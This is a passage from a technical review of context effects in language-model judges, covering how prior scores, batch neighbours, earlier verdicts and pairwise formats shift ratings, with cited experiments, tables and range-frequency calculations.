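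The difference between the rows is the effect of the mix. "Yes" was about 6 points more likely after a mostly-no history than after a mostly-yes one, which is a weak contrast effect. The effect was stronger for items that Temkit classed as borderline, where his regression implies that "yes" became about 21 points more likely after a mostly-no history and 4 points more likely after a mostly-yes one.

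Range-frequency theory predicts this direction. The verdicts in the histories were correct, so a mostly-no history consisted mostly of bad code, rude comments or unhealthy meals, and a borderline item should look better by comparison. But the models may have been reacting against a long run of the same answer, as people sometimes do when they judge cases in sequence. Temkit always changed the items and their verdicts together, so his experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

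Temkit also found that verdicts shifted more on uncertain items. The average bias score was −0.135 for items on which a model's verdicts had varied strongly in a new conversation, and −0.041 for items on which it had always given the same verdict. These averages also mix the three histories, but the regression shows the same pattern. People most need a reliable judge for borderline items, so the larger shift on those items matters more than the small overall shift.

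The number of earlier turns had almost no correlation with the bias score, either overall or in mostly-no histories alone. Temkit tried no fewer than five turns, so the effect may appear even sooner. The result does not seem to hold for every model, since Llama 3.2 3B gave the token "yes" a higher probability after 50 turns than after five.

In another test, five turns with mostly "no" verdicts had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or scattered through it. Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant. However, the verdicts in the other 45 turns were balanced, and a fully balanced history had already shifted the same two models by about as much on the same items. The five turns may therefore have added nothing in any position.

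Whether the earlier turns contain judgments seems to matter. When Temkit replaced the balanced verdicts with 50 questions and answers about facts such as the capital of France, GPT-4.1 Nano's probability of "no" fell by 5 points instead of 30, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell by 18 points instead of 45.

### Other agents' answers without scores

Judges sometimes assess the final answer of a system in which several models discuss a question. A judge that can read the discussion sees other answers to the question but usually no scores. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5 with and without such a discussion. They wrote the discussion themselves as statements from six named people, who all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or were evenly split.

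The judges' ratings shifted in opposite directions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse. Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear effect there but behaved like Mistral-7B on two other benchmarks. In the fitted statistical model, six correct statements multiplied the odds of exceeding any given score by about 1.9 for Mistral-7B and about 0.7 for Gemma-2-9B.

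These shifts are hard to classify as assimilation or contrast because the analysis does not account for whether the rated answer agreed with the discussion. If all six people are wrong, a judge that relies on them should give a lower rating to a correct answer but a higher rating to one that repeats their mistake. The statistical model combines these two cases. It also assumes that wrong statements have exactly the opposite effect to correct ones and that a split discussion has no effect, so it cannot detect a judge that becomes stricter whenever it is given a discussion.

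The ratings were also not very reliable. Without the answer key, the four open-weight judges gave a correct benchmark answer a 4 or 5 only 73.3% of the time. If different judges react in opposite directions, no single correction will work for all of them. Guerra and colleagues have not yet tested an instruction to ignore the discussion.

### How closely do these designs resemble anchor examples?

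Each of these designs shares only some features with a scored anchor example.

| Context | What it concerns | Other answers or items shown | Scores or verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prior score | The answer being rated | No | Yes |
| Another judge's scores and reasons | The answer being rated | No | Yes |
| History of yes-or-no verdicts | Other items | Yes | Yes |
| Other agents' answers | The same question | Yes | No |
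| Scored anchor example | Another question | Yes | Yes |

A prior score probably pulls the next score more strongly than an example's score does. If a prior score appears genuine, a judge has some reason to use it, because it would be evidence about the answer being judged. An example's score gives no such evidence, because it was given to a different answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not tell their judges that the prior scores were random, so their judges had this reason to use them.

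Temkit's histories are closer to anchor examples, since they pair other items with verdicts. But the verdicts appeared as the model's own earlier replies, while a developer presents anchor examples as a standard to follow. A model might depart more easily from its own replies than from a standard. The models in his experiment could also answer only yes or no, so the results cannot show whether ratings on a longer scale would shift, stretch or bunch together.

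Xie and Alanwar changed earlier verdicts while keeping the texts the same, but they did this in batches of items, not in anchor examples. They stopped a model just before it wrote its verdict on one item and replaced its verdicts on the earlier items with verdicts from another batch. This changed 7–23% of the decisions on harmful comments and students' answers. Lowering each earlier verdict by one level, where possible, changed 8–54%. The earlier verdicts clearly influence the next one, but Xie and Alanwar don't report whether the decisions moved toward the new verdicts or away from them.

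## Do other items in the prompt push a score away or stretch the scale?

When a language model judges several items in one prompt, strong items usually lower the scores of later ones. This contrast effect is the opposite of what tends to happen with scored reference answers and prior scores. There is less evidence that other items stretch the scale, and it comes from ratings of money won or lost, not ratings of answers.

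### Relevant passages lower later scores

Search engine developers need relevance labels, which record how well each document answers a query. In 2013, Scholer and colleagues found that people gave documents higher relevance scores if the first ones they saw were poor. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models show this effect, known as threshold priming.

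They used ten queries, such as one about the length of a flea's life cycle, and passages with known relevance grades from 0 to 3. In each trial, they drew four or eight passages with a grade of 2 and placed them after either irrelevant passages (grade 0) or highly relevant ones (grade 3). The model received the whole batch in one prompt, with a description of each score but no scored examples, and returned all the scores together. They ran 20 trials per query.

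The table shows how much lower or higher the grade-2 passages scored, on average, when they followed highly relevant passages instead of irrelevant ones.

| Model | 4 earlier, 4 later passages | 4 earlier, 8 later | 8 earlier, 8 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4 | −0.59 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| LLaMa2-13B | −0.39 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| LLaMa2-70B | −0.39 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

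The first three models showed contrast in every set-up. LLaMa2-70B showed it only in the shortest batches, and the effect reversed in the longest ones. The reversal is weak evidence of assimilation because it was barely significant (p = 0.049) and varied by query, with scores after relevant passages significantly higher for five queries and significantly lower for two. Chen and colleagues suggest that LLaMa2-70B may have anchored on the earlier passages, but they did not test this.

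Range-frequency theory explains part of the pattern. Suppose the rubric fixes the ends of the range at 0 and 3, so that only the ranks of the later passages change. With m earlier passages and n later ones, and tied passages sharing their average rank, the frequency value of a later passage differs between the two batches by m/(m + n − 1). The predicted difference in score is therefore

3 × (1 − w) × m/(m + n − 1).

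With w = 0.5, this gives predicted effects of 0.86, 0.55 and 0.80 points for the three set-ups. As predicted, both GPT models showed the smallest effect with four earlier and eight later passages. But their effects were smaller than predicted, and the largest was in the third set-up instead of the first. The theory also does not explain why the effect faded in the LLaMa models as the batches got longer. If the batch alone set the range, the theory would predict a gap of more than 2 points, because the same passages would be the best in one batch and the worst in the other. The rubric probably prevented a gap that large.

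The shift could also have a more rational explanation. The passages in a batch all respond to the same query, so the judge can use a perfect answer to see what the others lack, much as it would use a reference answer. But this did not make the GPT models' scores more accurate on average. In the shortest batches, where the right score for the later passages was 2, GPT-4 gave them an average of 1.67 after irrelevant passages and 1.08 after relevant ones.

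The experiment cannot show whether contrast shifts all scores equally or changes the gaps between them, because every later passage had the same grade. Distinguishing the two would require later passages with several different grades in the same batch.

In a follow-up study, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by telling models to imitate people with particular personalities. They tested two LLaMA 3 models and GPT-3.5 on 49 queries, in eight set-ups that varied the batch length and the grade of the later passages. Imitating a very open person reduced the measured effect in all eight set-ups for the larger LLaMA model and in seven for the smaller one, but in only two for GPT-3.5. Imitating an emotionally stable person reduced it in six of the eight set-ups for each model.

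These counts provide little evidence about contrast, because the measure was the absolute difference between the average scores in the two batches. This difference does not show which batch scored higher, and it includes random variation as if it were priming. A judge that gave every passage a 2 would appear to have no priming. The team did not test whether the personalities made the scores more accurate, so the results are a poor reason to add a personality to a judge's prompt.

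### An acceptance makes the next one less likely

Li and Ding found contrast in more recent models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 batches. Every batch contained all 30 in a new random order, and the three judges received the same orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those just after an acceptance. The gap is 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

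Part of this gap could arise even if the order had no effect on Gemini's verdicts. If a judge always accepts the same 20 proposals and rejects the other 10, the proposal after an acceptance is one of the other 29, of which the judge accepts 19 (65.5%). After a rejection, it accepts 20 of the other 29 (69.0%). This gap of 1/29, about 3.4 points, arises only because no proposal appears twice in a batch. It would be smaller if the judge's verdict on each proposal varied between batches, so this artefact can explain at most 3.4 points. Even the lower end of the interval for Gemini's gap is above that.

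Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that takes the quality of each proposal into account. In its simplest form, the probability of acceptance is

P(accept) = σ(θ + βY + γF + u), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the proposal's quality as the judge sees it, and Y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if not. F is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 for the rest, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Each proposal has its own θ, so the model in effect compares a proposal with itself in different positions, which removes the artefact.

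The effect of the previous verdict, β, was negative for all three judges. For Gemini it was −0.53, which means that a proposal with a 70% chance of acceptance after a rejection would have a 58% chance after an acceptance. This 12-point drop is bigger than the raw gap of 6.4 points for two reasons. Gemini gives some proposals nearly the same verdict every time, so the previous verdict hardly affects them. Acceptances also cluster in batches where the judge is lenient, which makes the raw gap smaller.

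Verdicts further back also affected the other two judges. Claude's verdicts depended on each of the previous three, and GPT-5.4-mini's on the previous verdict and the one three places back. Claude was also much more lenient with the first item. In a simulation based on its fitted values, with six equally good items in a batch, Claude accepts the first item 91% of the time and the second only 42%.

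The model also predicted new data well. Li and Ding collected 100 more batches and checked how often each verdict came one, two or three places after another. The model's 95% intervals contained 34 of the 36 frequencies.

The model does not show why β is negative, because it includes the previous verdict but not the quality of the previous proposal, and good proposals usually get accepted. The judge could be comparing each proposal with the last one, reacting to its own verdict, or trying to accept a certain share of the batch. A strict quota seems unlikely, since leniency varied a lot between batches. Adding the previous proposal's θ to the formula would help separate the first two explanations, because a borderline proposal is accepted in some batches and rejected in others.

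### When averaging over orders misleads

A common remedy for order effects is to shuffle the items many times and average the verdicts. According to Li and Ding, this works for ranking single items. Over many random orders, every proposal follows roughly the same mix of acceptances and rejections. A better proposal is more likely to be accepted in any given context, so it ends up with a higher average. The mix differs slightly between proposals because a proposal never follows itself, so two proposals of nearly equal quality could still be ranked in the wrong order.

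Averaging can fail when comparing two groups, such as the outputs of two versions of a model. Suppose group A contains two proposals with qualities θ of 0 and 4, and group B contains two with a quality of 2. Without context effects, the acceptance rates in group A are 50% and 98%, which average 74%. Both proposals in group B have a rate of 88%. The groups have the same average quality, but B looks 14 percentage points better.

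This happens because σ flattens near 100%, so the extra quality of the best proposal in group A barely raises its score. Below 50% the curve bends the other way, and the more varied group looks better. Shuffling doesn't fix this, and more data makes the wrong answer more certain. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 items with the same average quality and very different spreads. Plain averaging favoured the more varied group in 83% of runs with 30 batches and in 98% with 150 batches. Comparing the fitted values of θ favoured each group about half the time, as it should.

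The items in the example don't influence each other, so the problem is not strictly a context effect. It also depends on defining a group's quality as the average of θ. Someone who only wants to know which group the judge accepts more often can use the plain average. Context adds to the problem because a strict or lenient context moves items along the curve, which changes how much a difference in quality affects the acceptance rate.

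Li and Ding give a real case in which the choice between plain averages and the fitted model affected the conclusion. Three judges assessed 30 pairs of statistical terms, half from each of two methods for finding related terms. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the plain averages favoured the method that human assessors had preferred. They were inconclusive with Claude and favoured the other method with Gemini. The fitted model agreed with the human assessment for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, and was inconclusive for Gemini, which had accepted 86% of the pairs. The human assessment is a weak standard, though, because it comes from a paper Li co-wrote that introduced the preferred method.

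### Do ratings spread out when items appear together?

An accept-or-reject verdict can show contrast but not a stretched scale. The best evidence on stretching comes from the ratings of wins and losses that Marks and Vollberg collected. They described these ratings with a curve:

rating = b × amount^ρ.

If the exponent ρ is 1, the curve is a straight line, and if it is 0.2, a win ten times as large gets a rating only 1.6 times as high. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano rated the amounts separately, all together, and one at a time with their own earlier ratings in the prompt. The table gives the exponents.

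| | Separately | With earlier ratings | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, wins | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.5, losses | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, wins | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, losses | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

A second experiment, about rises and falls in share prices, showed the same progression. The fitted curves for Kimi K2.5 give these ratings for four of the wins.

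| Win | Separately | With earlier ratings | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| £2 | 21 | 16 | 9 |
| £6 | 26 | 30 | 26 |
| £12 | 30 | 44 | 50 |

The ratings spread out unevenly. They fall for small wins and rise for the largest ones. No formula of the form a + b × old rating turns the first column into the last, so the relative spacing of the ratings has changed as well as the width of the scale.

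Kimi's ratings look like a range effect. A prompt that shows only £2 doesn't indicate whether that is a small or a large win in this experiment. When the prompt includes all the amounts, £12 is clearly the largest. Kimi rated it at the top of the scale and the other wins almost in proportion, as the range value predicts.

GPT-5 nano's exponent was even higher, but for a different reason. In 25 of its 30 runs with all the amounts together, it returned the amount as the rating, rounded to a whole number, so a win of £12 got a 12 on a scale that goes up to 50. A range effect should have spread the ratings over the whole scale, so these runs are no evidence of one, even though they produce a nearly perfect straight line. Any estimate that w is close to 1 can therefore rest only on Kimi's ratings and GPT-5 nano's other five runs.

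The change in response format is a further problem, because models that rated the amounts together wrote one long list of numbers, which may itself encourage them to spread their ratings out. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge this and point to the condition with earlier ratings, in which the models still answered one question at a time. The exponents rose there too, but only a fifth to a half of the way to their values in the joint condition. The remaining gap could be due to the list format or to the smaller context, since a model that rates one amount at a time isn't shown the full range until late in the sequence. Individual runs in the condition with earlier ratings also varied widely, from nearly straight lines to curves that were almost steps.

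A cleaner test would show all 40 amounts in every prompt and ask for a rating of only one. If the ratings still rose in a straight line, the list format could not be the cause.

### Toward or away: comparing the studies

The next table compares these results with the main findings on scored examples and earlier verdicts. "Toward" means assimilation, and "away" means contrast with either the verdicts or the quality of the other items.

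| Study | Other material in the prompt | Source of its scores or verdicts | Response | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Reference answer scored 1 to 4 | Developer | 1 to 5 | Toward |
| Yoshida | Last example essay | Experts | Five points | Toward in GPT-3.5, almost none in GPT-4 |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Four examples | Developer | Accept or reject | Toward, but only with three acceptances |
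| Kapetanovic and colleagues | Prior score of the same answer | An apparent earlier judge | 0 to 5 | Toward in most judges |
| Chen and colleagues | Other passages for the same query | The judge itself | 0 to 3 | Away, except LLaMa2-70B in longer batches |
| Li and Ding | Other proposals | The judge itself | Accept or reject | Away |
| Temkit | Other items | Presented as the judge's own | Yes or no | Away, weakly |

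The type of response does not explain the difference. Judges showed contrast whether they had two verdicts or four scores to choose from, and they showed assimilation on both short and longer scales.

The source of the scores fits the table much better. Judges moved toward scores that came from someone else and away from verdicts that were, or seemed to be, their own. This makes some sense, because a developer's score shows how to use the scale, while the judge's own verdict adds no new information. But the two groups of studies also differ in other ways. The studies with outside scores showed the judge a few other answers at most, and sometimes none, while the batches and histories contained between 5 and 50 items. In two of the studies with outside scores, the score also concerned the same question or answer that the judge was rating. Nobody appears to have shown a judge the same items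 with the same verdicts twice, once as the developer's examples and once as its own earlier replies.

Alternatively, a judge may move toward the scores it sees and away from the quality of the texts, with the more prominent of the two determining the direction of the shift. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* found opposed effects of this kind. In the experiment with prior scores, the prompt contained a number and no other answer, so only the pull toward the score could operate. The threshold-priming prompt contained no scores, so the judge had to work out the quality of each passage itself. Temkit's histories contained both items and verdicts, so the two effects may have largely cancelled out, which could explain why the contrast there was so weak.

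Experiments by Xie and Alanwar confirm that the neighbours' texts and the judge's earlier verdicts each affect its decisions. Swapping the texts for those of another batch, while keeping the verdicts, changed 9–26% of decisions. Swapping only the verdicts had a similar effect. Swapping both changed 9–22%, less than the two separate effects added together, so a fixed share of the change can't be assigned to each. Their test with lowered verdicts could still show the direction of the effect, which they don't report. If the next verdict tended to fall, the judge was assimilating to its earlier verdicts, and if it tended to rise, the judge was contrasting with them.

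Range-frequency theory ignores order, so their results also limit how much it can explain in ordinary batches. In batches of 25 random items, the choice of items alone accounted for only 11–22% of the variation in a judge's underlying scores between batches, while the order of the neighbours accounted for 42–69% in the main experiment. Random batches tend to contain similar mixes of good and bad items, so the choice of items probably matters more when someone selects mostly strong or mostly weak ones, as a developer might with anchor examples.

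The most useful missing experiment would vary an example's quality and its printed score independently. The judge would rate the same answer after a strong or a weak example, each shown with either a high or a low score. If judges move their ratings toward the printed score but judge the answer by contrast with the example's text, the rating should rise with the example's score and fall with its quality.

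But a judge that uses the examples correctly would show the same two effects, because a strong answer with a low score implies strict marking and a weak answer with a high score implies generous marking. To tell bias from proper use of the scale, the experiment would need another condition in which the prompt says the scores were assigned at random. A judge that was only learning the scale should then ignore the scores.

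## Does pairwise comparison avoid the problem?

Pairwise comparison avoids only part of the problem. The judge picks the better of two answers, so a shift that affects both equally doesn't change the result. But according to range-frequency theory, a fixed set of anchor examples shouldn't reverse the order of two answers even when the judge scores them separately. Comparison helps most when scores are too coarse to separate close answers, but it also adds its own context, which can change the winner.

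### Why anchor examples should not change the order

Suppose a judge rates two answers, of quality 60 and 65, in separate prompts with the same five anchor examples. If both answers lie between the worst and best examples, the better answer has the higher range value. Its frequency value is at least as high, because it outranks every example that the other answer outranks. So its rating must be higher whenever w is above 0.

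The examples do change the gap between the two ratings. On a scale from 1 to 10, the gap is

9 × [w × (65 − 60)/(Smax − Smin) + (1 − w) × k/5],

where k is the number of examples whose quality lies between 60 and 65. The table uses w = 0.5.

| Quality of the examples | Rating of answer 60 | Rating of answer 65 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0, 20, 62, 80, 100 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 1.1 |

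The correct gap between the two answers is 0.45 points. The gap in the judge's scores is half that when no example falls between the answers, and more than double when one does. If the judge returns whole numbers, both answers get a 5 with the first set of examples, but they get a 6 and a 7 with the second. Rounding can therefore erase an order that the theory preserves. Two answers that are both better than every example also tie, at 10.

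The argument fails when the two answers are rated with different examples. With mostly low examples (0, 10, 20, 30 and 100), the answer of quality 60 gets a 7.3. The answer of quality 65 gets a 4.8 with the first set in the table, so the worse answer scores 2.5 points higher. A pairwise comparison prevents this by putting both answers in one prompt, but rating both answers with the same examples would also prevent it.

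The argument also assumes that the judge forms an overall impression of each answer before comparing it with the examples. If it judged accuracy and clarity separately, as people seemed to do with salary and merit in Mellers's study, the examples could change how much each quality counts, and a clear answer could move above a more accurate one in the ranking.

### What a comparison leaves out and what it adds

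A comparison doesn't record how good either answer is. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, gives each answer a strength and sets

P(A beats B) = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1/(1 + e^(b − a)),

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. Only the difference between them matters, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. One poor answer can beat another poor answer 70% of the time, just as one excellent answer can beat another. Comparisons alone therefore can't tell a developer whether an answer passes, unless the opponent is one whose quality people have already checked.

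A comparison also gives the judge new context. The other answer may draw attention to a feature, such as a confident tone, that the judge would have ignored when scoring one answer alone. The judge may also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. When the judge compares every answer with the same reference answer, the results depend on the choice of reference too.

### A second answer can help more than scored examples

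In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found that judges graded answers more accurately two at a time than one at a time. They tested eight models as judges on answers in 47 language varieties. The judges used a rubric to grade each answer from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency, tone and local knowledge. Each answer appeared by itself, by itself after three graded examples (one poor, one average and one good), or beside another answer to the same prompt. The table gives averages over the eight judges. Macro-F1 measures grading accuracy, with equal weight on each of the five grades. The last column shows how often a judge's grades for two answers implied the same winner, or the same tie, as the human grades.

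| What the judge saw | Macro-F1 | Correct preference |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 26.5 | 41.5% |
| One answer and three graded examples | 30.6 | 41.7% |
| Two answers, no examples | 35.9 | 56.8% |

The examples made the grades more accurate but barely affected how often the judge preferred the right answer. One would expect this if the examples taught the judge the scale without making it better at telling the answers apart. Including the second answer improved both measures.

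But these judges gave both answers absolute ratings in a single prompt, and Whitehouse and colleagues derived the preference from those ratings instead of asking for a winner. The experiment therefore shows that seeing a second answer helps, but it doesn't test whether asking the judge to choose between them does. An answer's rating could also change depending on which answer it is paired with, which is itself a context effect.

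The test may also favour the side-by-side judges because the human raters saw both answers together. If a strong answer made the other look worse to the raters, a judge shown the same pair was more likely to match their grades.

The rubric raised macro-F1 by 4.3 points on average with one answer in the prompt, but by only about 1 point with two. Adding graded examples to the pairs raised macro-F1 by 0.6 points in the one model tested. The second answer, the rubric and the examples therefore seem to help the judge in some of the same ways.

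### Finer scores can match comparisons

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that absolute ratings can match or outperform comparisons if they keep more of the judge's information. They had five open-weight models assess fear of immigration in survey responses, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in congressional hearings. The models either scored each text from 1 to 9 or chose which of two texts showed more of the quality. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to convert both the models' comparisons and human comparisons into scores, and treated the human scores as the standard.

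Comparisons worked better when the models wrote a number as their score. The written scores bunched on a few values, and Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements a 1 or an 8. Licht and colleagues then replaced the written score with an average of all nine possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each. Suppose a model gives a 7 a probability of 90% for one text and 55% for another, with the rest on 8. It would normally write 7 both times, but the weighted averages are 7.1 and 7.45.

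With this change and five randomly chosen examples in the prompt, absolute ratings ranked the texts at least as well as comparisons did. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's rank correlations with the human standard, with five examples in both formats.

| Texts | Weighted absolute ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Campaign advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 |

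The human standard came from comparisons, so any bias in it should have favoured comparisons. But comparisons were better at recovering the distances between texts in two of the three datasets. The weighted average also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

Adding examples sometimes made the scores a worse guide to how far apart the texts were, even though the order held up, as in the worked example. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding five examples raised the rank correlation for grandstanding from 0.57 to 0.61, but the typical error rose from 0.16 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Examples chosen to represent particular points on the scale did not consistently work better than random ones.

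Coarse scores also explain some of the contradictions between the two formats. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers on a 5-point scale and compare them in pairs. The formats disagreed on 23.3% of pairs, including cases where the scores tied but the comparison produced a winner. Finer scales and probability-weighted averages reduced the disagreement rate to 14.9%.

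The remaining conflicts don't prove that the scores were wrong, because the comparisons also contradicted one another. Wang and colleagues found that the verdicts could not all fit one ranking in 15.2% of the sets of answers they checked. For example, A might beat B and B might beat C, but A might not beat C. Most of these contradictions involved ties.

### Irrelevant differences can decide a comparison

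If two answers are equally good, any visible difference between them can become the reason to prefer one. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four Llama and Qwen models as judges. For pairs of answers from MT-Bench, they had a model rewrite the one the judge had liked less to make it more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. They instructed the model not to change the facts or correct mistakes. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in 9% when it scored them separately.

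Infrequent flips could mean that the scores were insensitive, since a judge that gave every answer a 7 would never change its preference. A second test makes this less likely. Tripathi and colleagues used prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, and paired an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke some of them. The two larger judges usually favored the right answer, both in comparisons and with absolute ratings. When the worse answer was made more assertive, their accuracy fell sharply in comparisons, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, but stayed about the same with absolute ratings.

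The team also gave the judges pairs in which both answers followed every rule. Absolute ratings tied 85–93% of the time, depending on the judge. In direct comparisons, the judges declared a tie only 2–7% of the time, although the prompt allowed one. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) likewise argues that comparison amplifies judges' biases.

A third answer can also affect how a judge orders the other two. When Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers, replacing one reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of cases. They don't report how often the order changed when the third answer stayed the same, so some of these reversals may be noise. Still, it isn't clear that asking for a ranking instead of scores removes context effects.

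### When the scores are nearly equal

A judge can pick a winner in a pairwise comparison even when its scores for the two answers are almost the same. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini two strong answers to each of 29 tasks. Each judge compared each pair 50 times, with the answers in random order, and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two answers differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

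On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts disagreed with its own most common verdict for that task. For 28% of the tasks, more than a fifth did. Over the whole set, it took 11 comparisons for the majority to match the result of all 50 with 95% probability. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but paraphrasing the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

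Yagubyan chose close pairs on purpose, so some instability is expected. If two answers really are equal, an even split in the judge's votes is useful information, and the mistake is trusting a single vote. The absolute ratings were noisy too: repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With that much noise in each score, the judge would rank the two answers in the wrong order about 40% of the time at the worked example's gap of 0.2 points, but only about 9% of the time at the gap of 1.1 points.

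GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A most of the time on 72% of the tasks, which Yagubyan interprets as a bias toward the first position. However, GPT-4o-mini had also written the A answers, so it may have been favouring its own writing.

If one of two answers with the same score wins consistently, the cause could be a bias or a real difference that the scores are too coarse to show. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides evidence of real differences. The task was to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different numbers, so 67% of the pairs tied.

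These ties made the scores a poor guide. Landesberg measured recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieved:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice)/(best choice − random choice),

where each term is the average quality of the chosen answer. Suppose the four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives all four the same score has to choose at random, so it gets 0.74 on average and recovers nothing. In the experiment, GPT-5's scores recovered only 21%.

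On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, its choices matched the labels on 78.5% of pairs. The judge could therefore often detect differences that its scores didn't show. Adjusting the scores afterwards can't reveal these differences if tied scores stay tied.

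The advantage disappeared when there were four answers and the judge compared every pair. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with absolute ratings and 12.3% with comparisons, and GPT-5's was 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. Comparisons may have done worse because they can contradict one another and leave several answers with the same number of wins.

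### The best and worst models make poor reference opponents

Benchmarks use a reference opponent because comparing every pair of models requires many more judgments. With 22 models and 750 prompts, comparing every pair takes 173,250 judgments, while using a single opponent takes about 16,000. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared every pair on the benchmark Arena-Hard v2.0 with each of five judges. They then checked what ranking each of the 22 models would have produced as the only opponent.

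With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B was the best opponent. The ranking based on comparisons with it had a correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, which means that only 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in a different order. The worst opponent was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, with 21 pairs in a different order. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, was almost as bad, with 20. The same pattern appeared with the other judges and on AlpacaEval.

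An opponent is useful only when it gets different results against different models. If o3 beats both A and B on a prompt, the two verdicts don't show which is better. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model.

A middling opponent separates more models because it splits them more evenly into winners and losers. Suppose the judge declares only wins and losses, and its verdicts are consistent. If m of the other 21 models beat the opponent on a prompt, the results separate m × (21 − m) of the 210 pairs among those 21. That is 110 pairs (52%) when m is 10, 20 pairs (10%) when m is 1, and none when m is 0.

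The judges in the experiment also rated each win as slight or clear, which separates more models. Even so, two models got different verdicts against o3 on only 45% of prompts on average. With o3 Mini, the most informative opponent, this rose to 61%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that detecting a small difference, where one model does better on 55% of the prompts with different verdicts, takes 617 such prompts. A benchmark would therefore need about 1,000 prompts with o3 Mini as the opponent, or nearly 1,400 with o3, but Arena-Hard v2.0 has only 750.

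The choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the best opponent to the worst lowered a judge's correlation with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31. When the judges compared every pair, the correlations of the best and worst judges differed by 0.18.

The opponent can cause this loss through uninformative comparisons, without changing how the judge assesses any answer. Advice about reference opponents therefore doesn't apply to anchor examples. An extreme answer makes comparisons uninformative when it is the opponent, but as an anchor example it can mark the end of the scale for the judge.

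### Which decisions suit each format

Absolute ratings suit release tests, but the pass mark has to match the judge's scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assess abstracts of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They compared absolute ratings with Elo, a chess rating system that updates papers' ratings after each comparison. On 232 papers, the two formats ranked the papers about equally well, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with reviewers' scores.

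With a pass mark of 6 out of 10, absolute ratings rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%. Part of Elo's advantage came from stretching its ratings to fill the scale from 1 to 10. Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, setting each format's pass mark so that it rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers did. Absolute ratings now agreed with the reviewers slightly better than Elo did, and they needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. The result supports resetting the pass mark, but it doesn't support letting this judge decide which papers to accept, because neither format was more accurate than rejecting every paper.

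Scored examples did not solve the problem. When Huang and Zhou added the three most similar papers from a pool with known scores, the correlation fell to 0.37. The judge's average rating rose by about 0.4 points from about 7.3, moving further from the pool's average of 5.1. Huang and Zhou mainly blame the narrow spread of the examples for the poor results.

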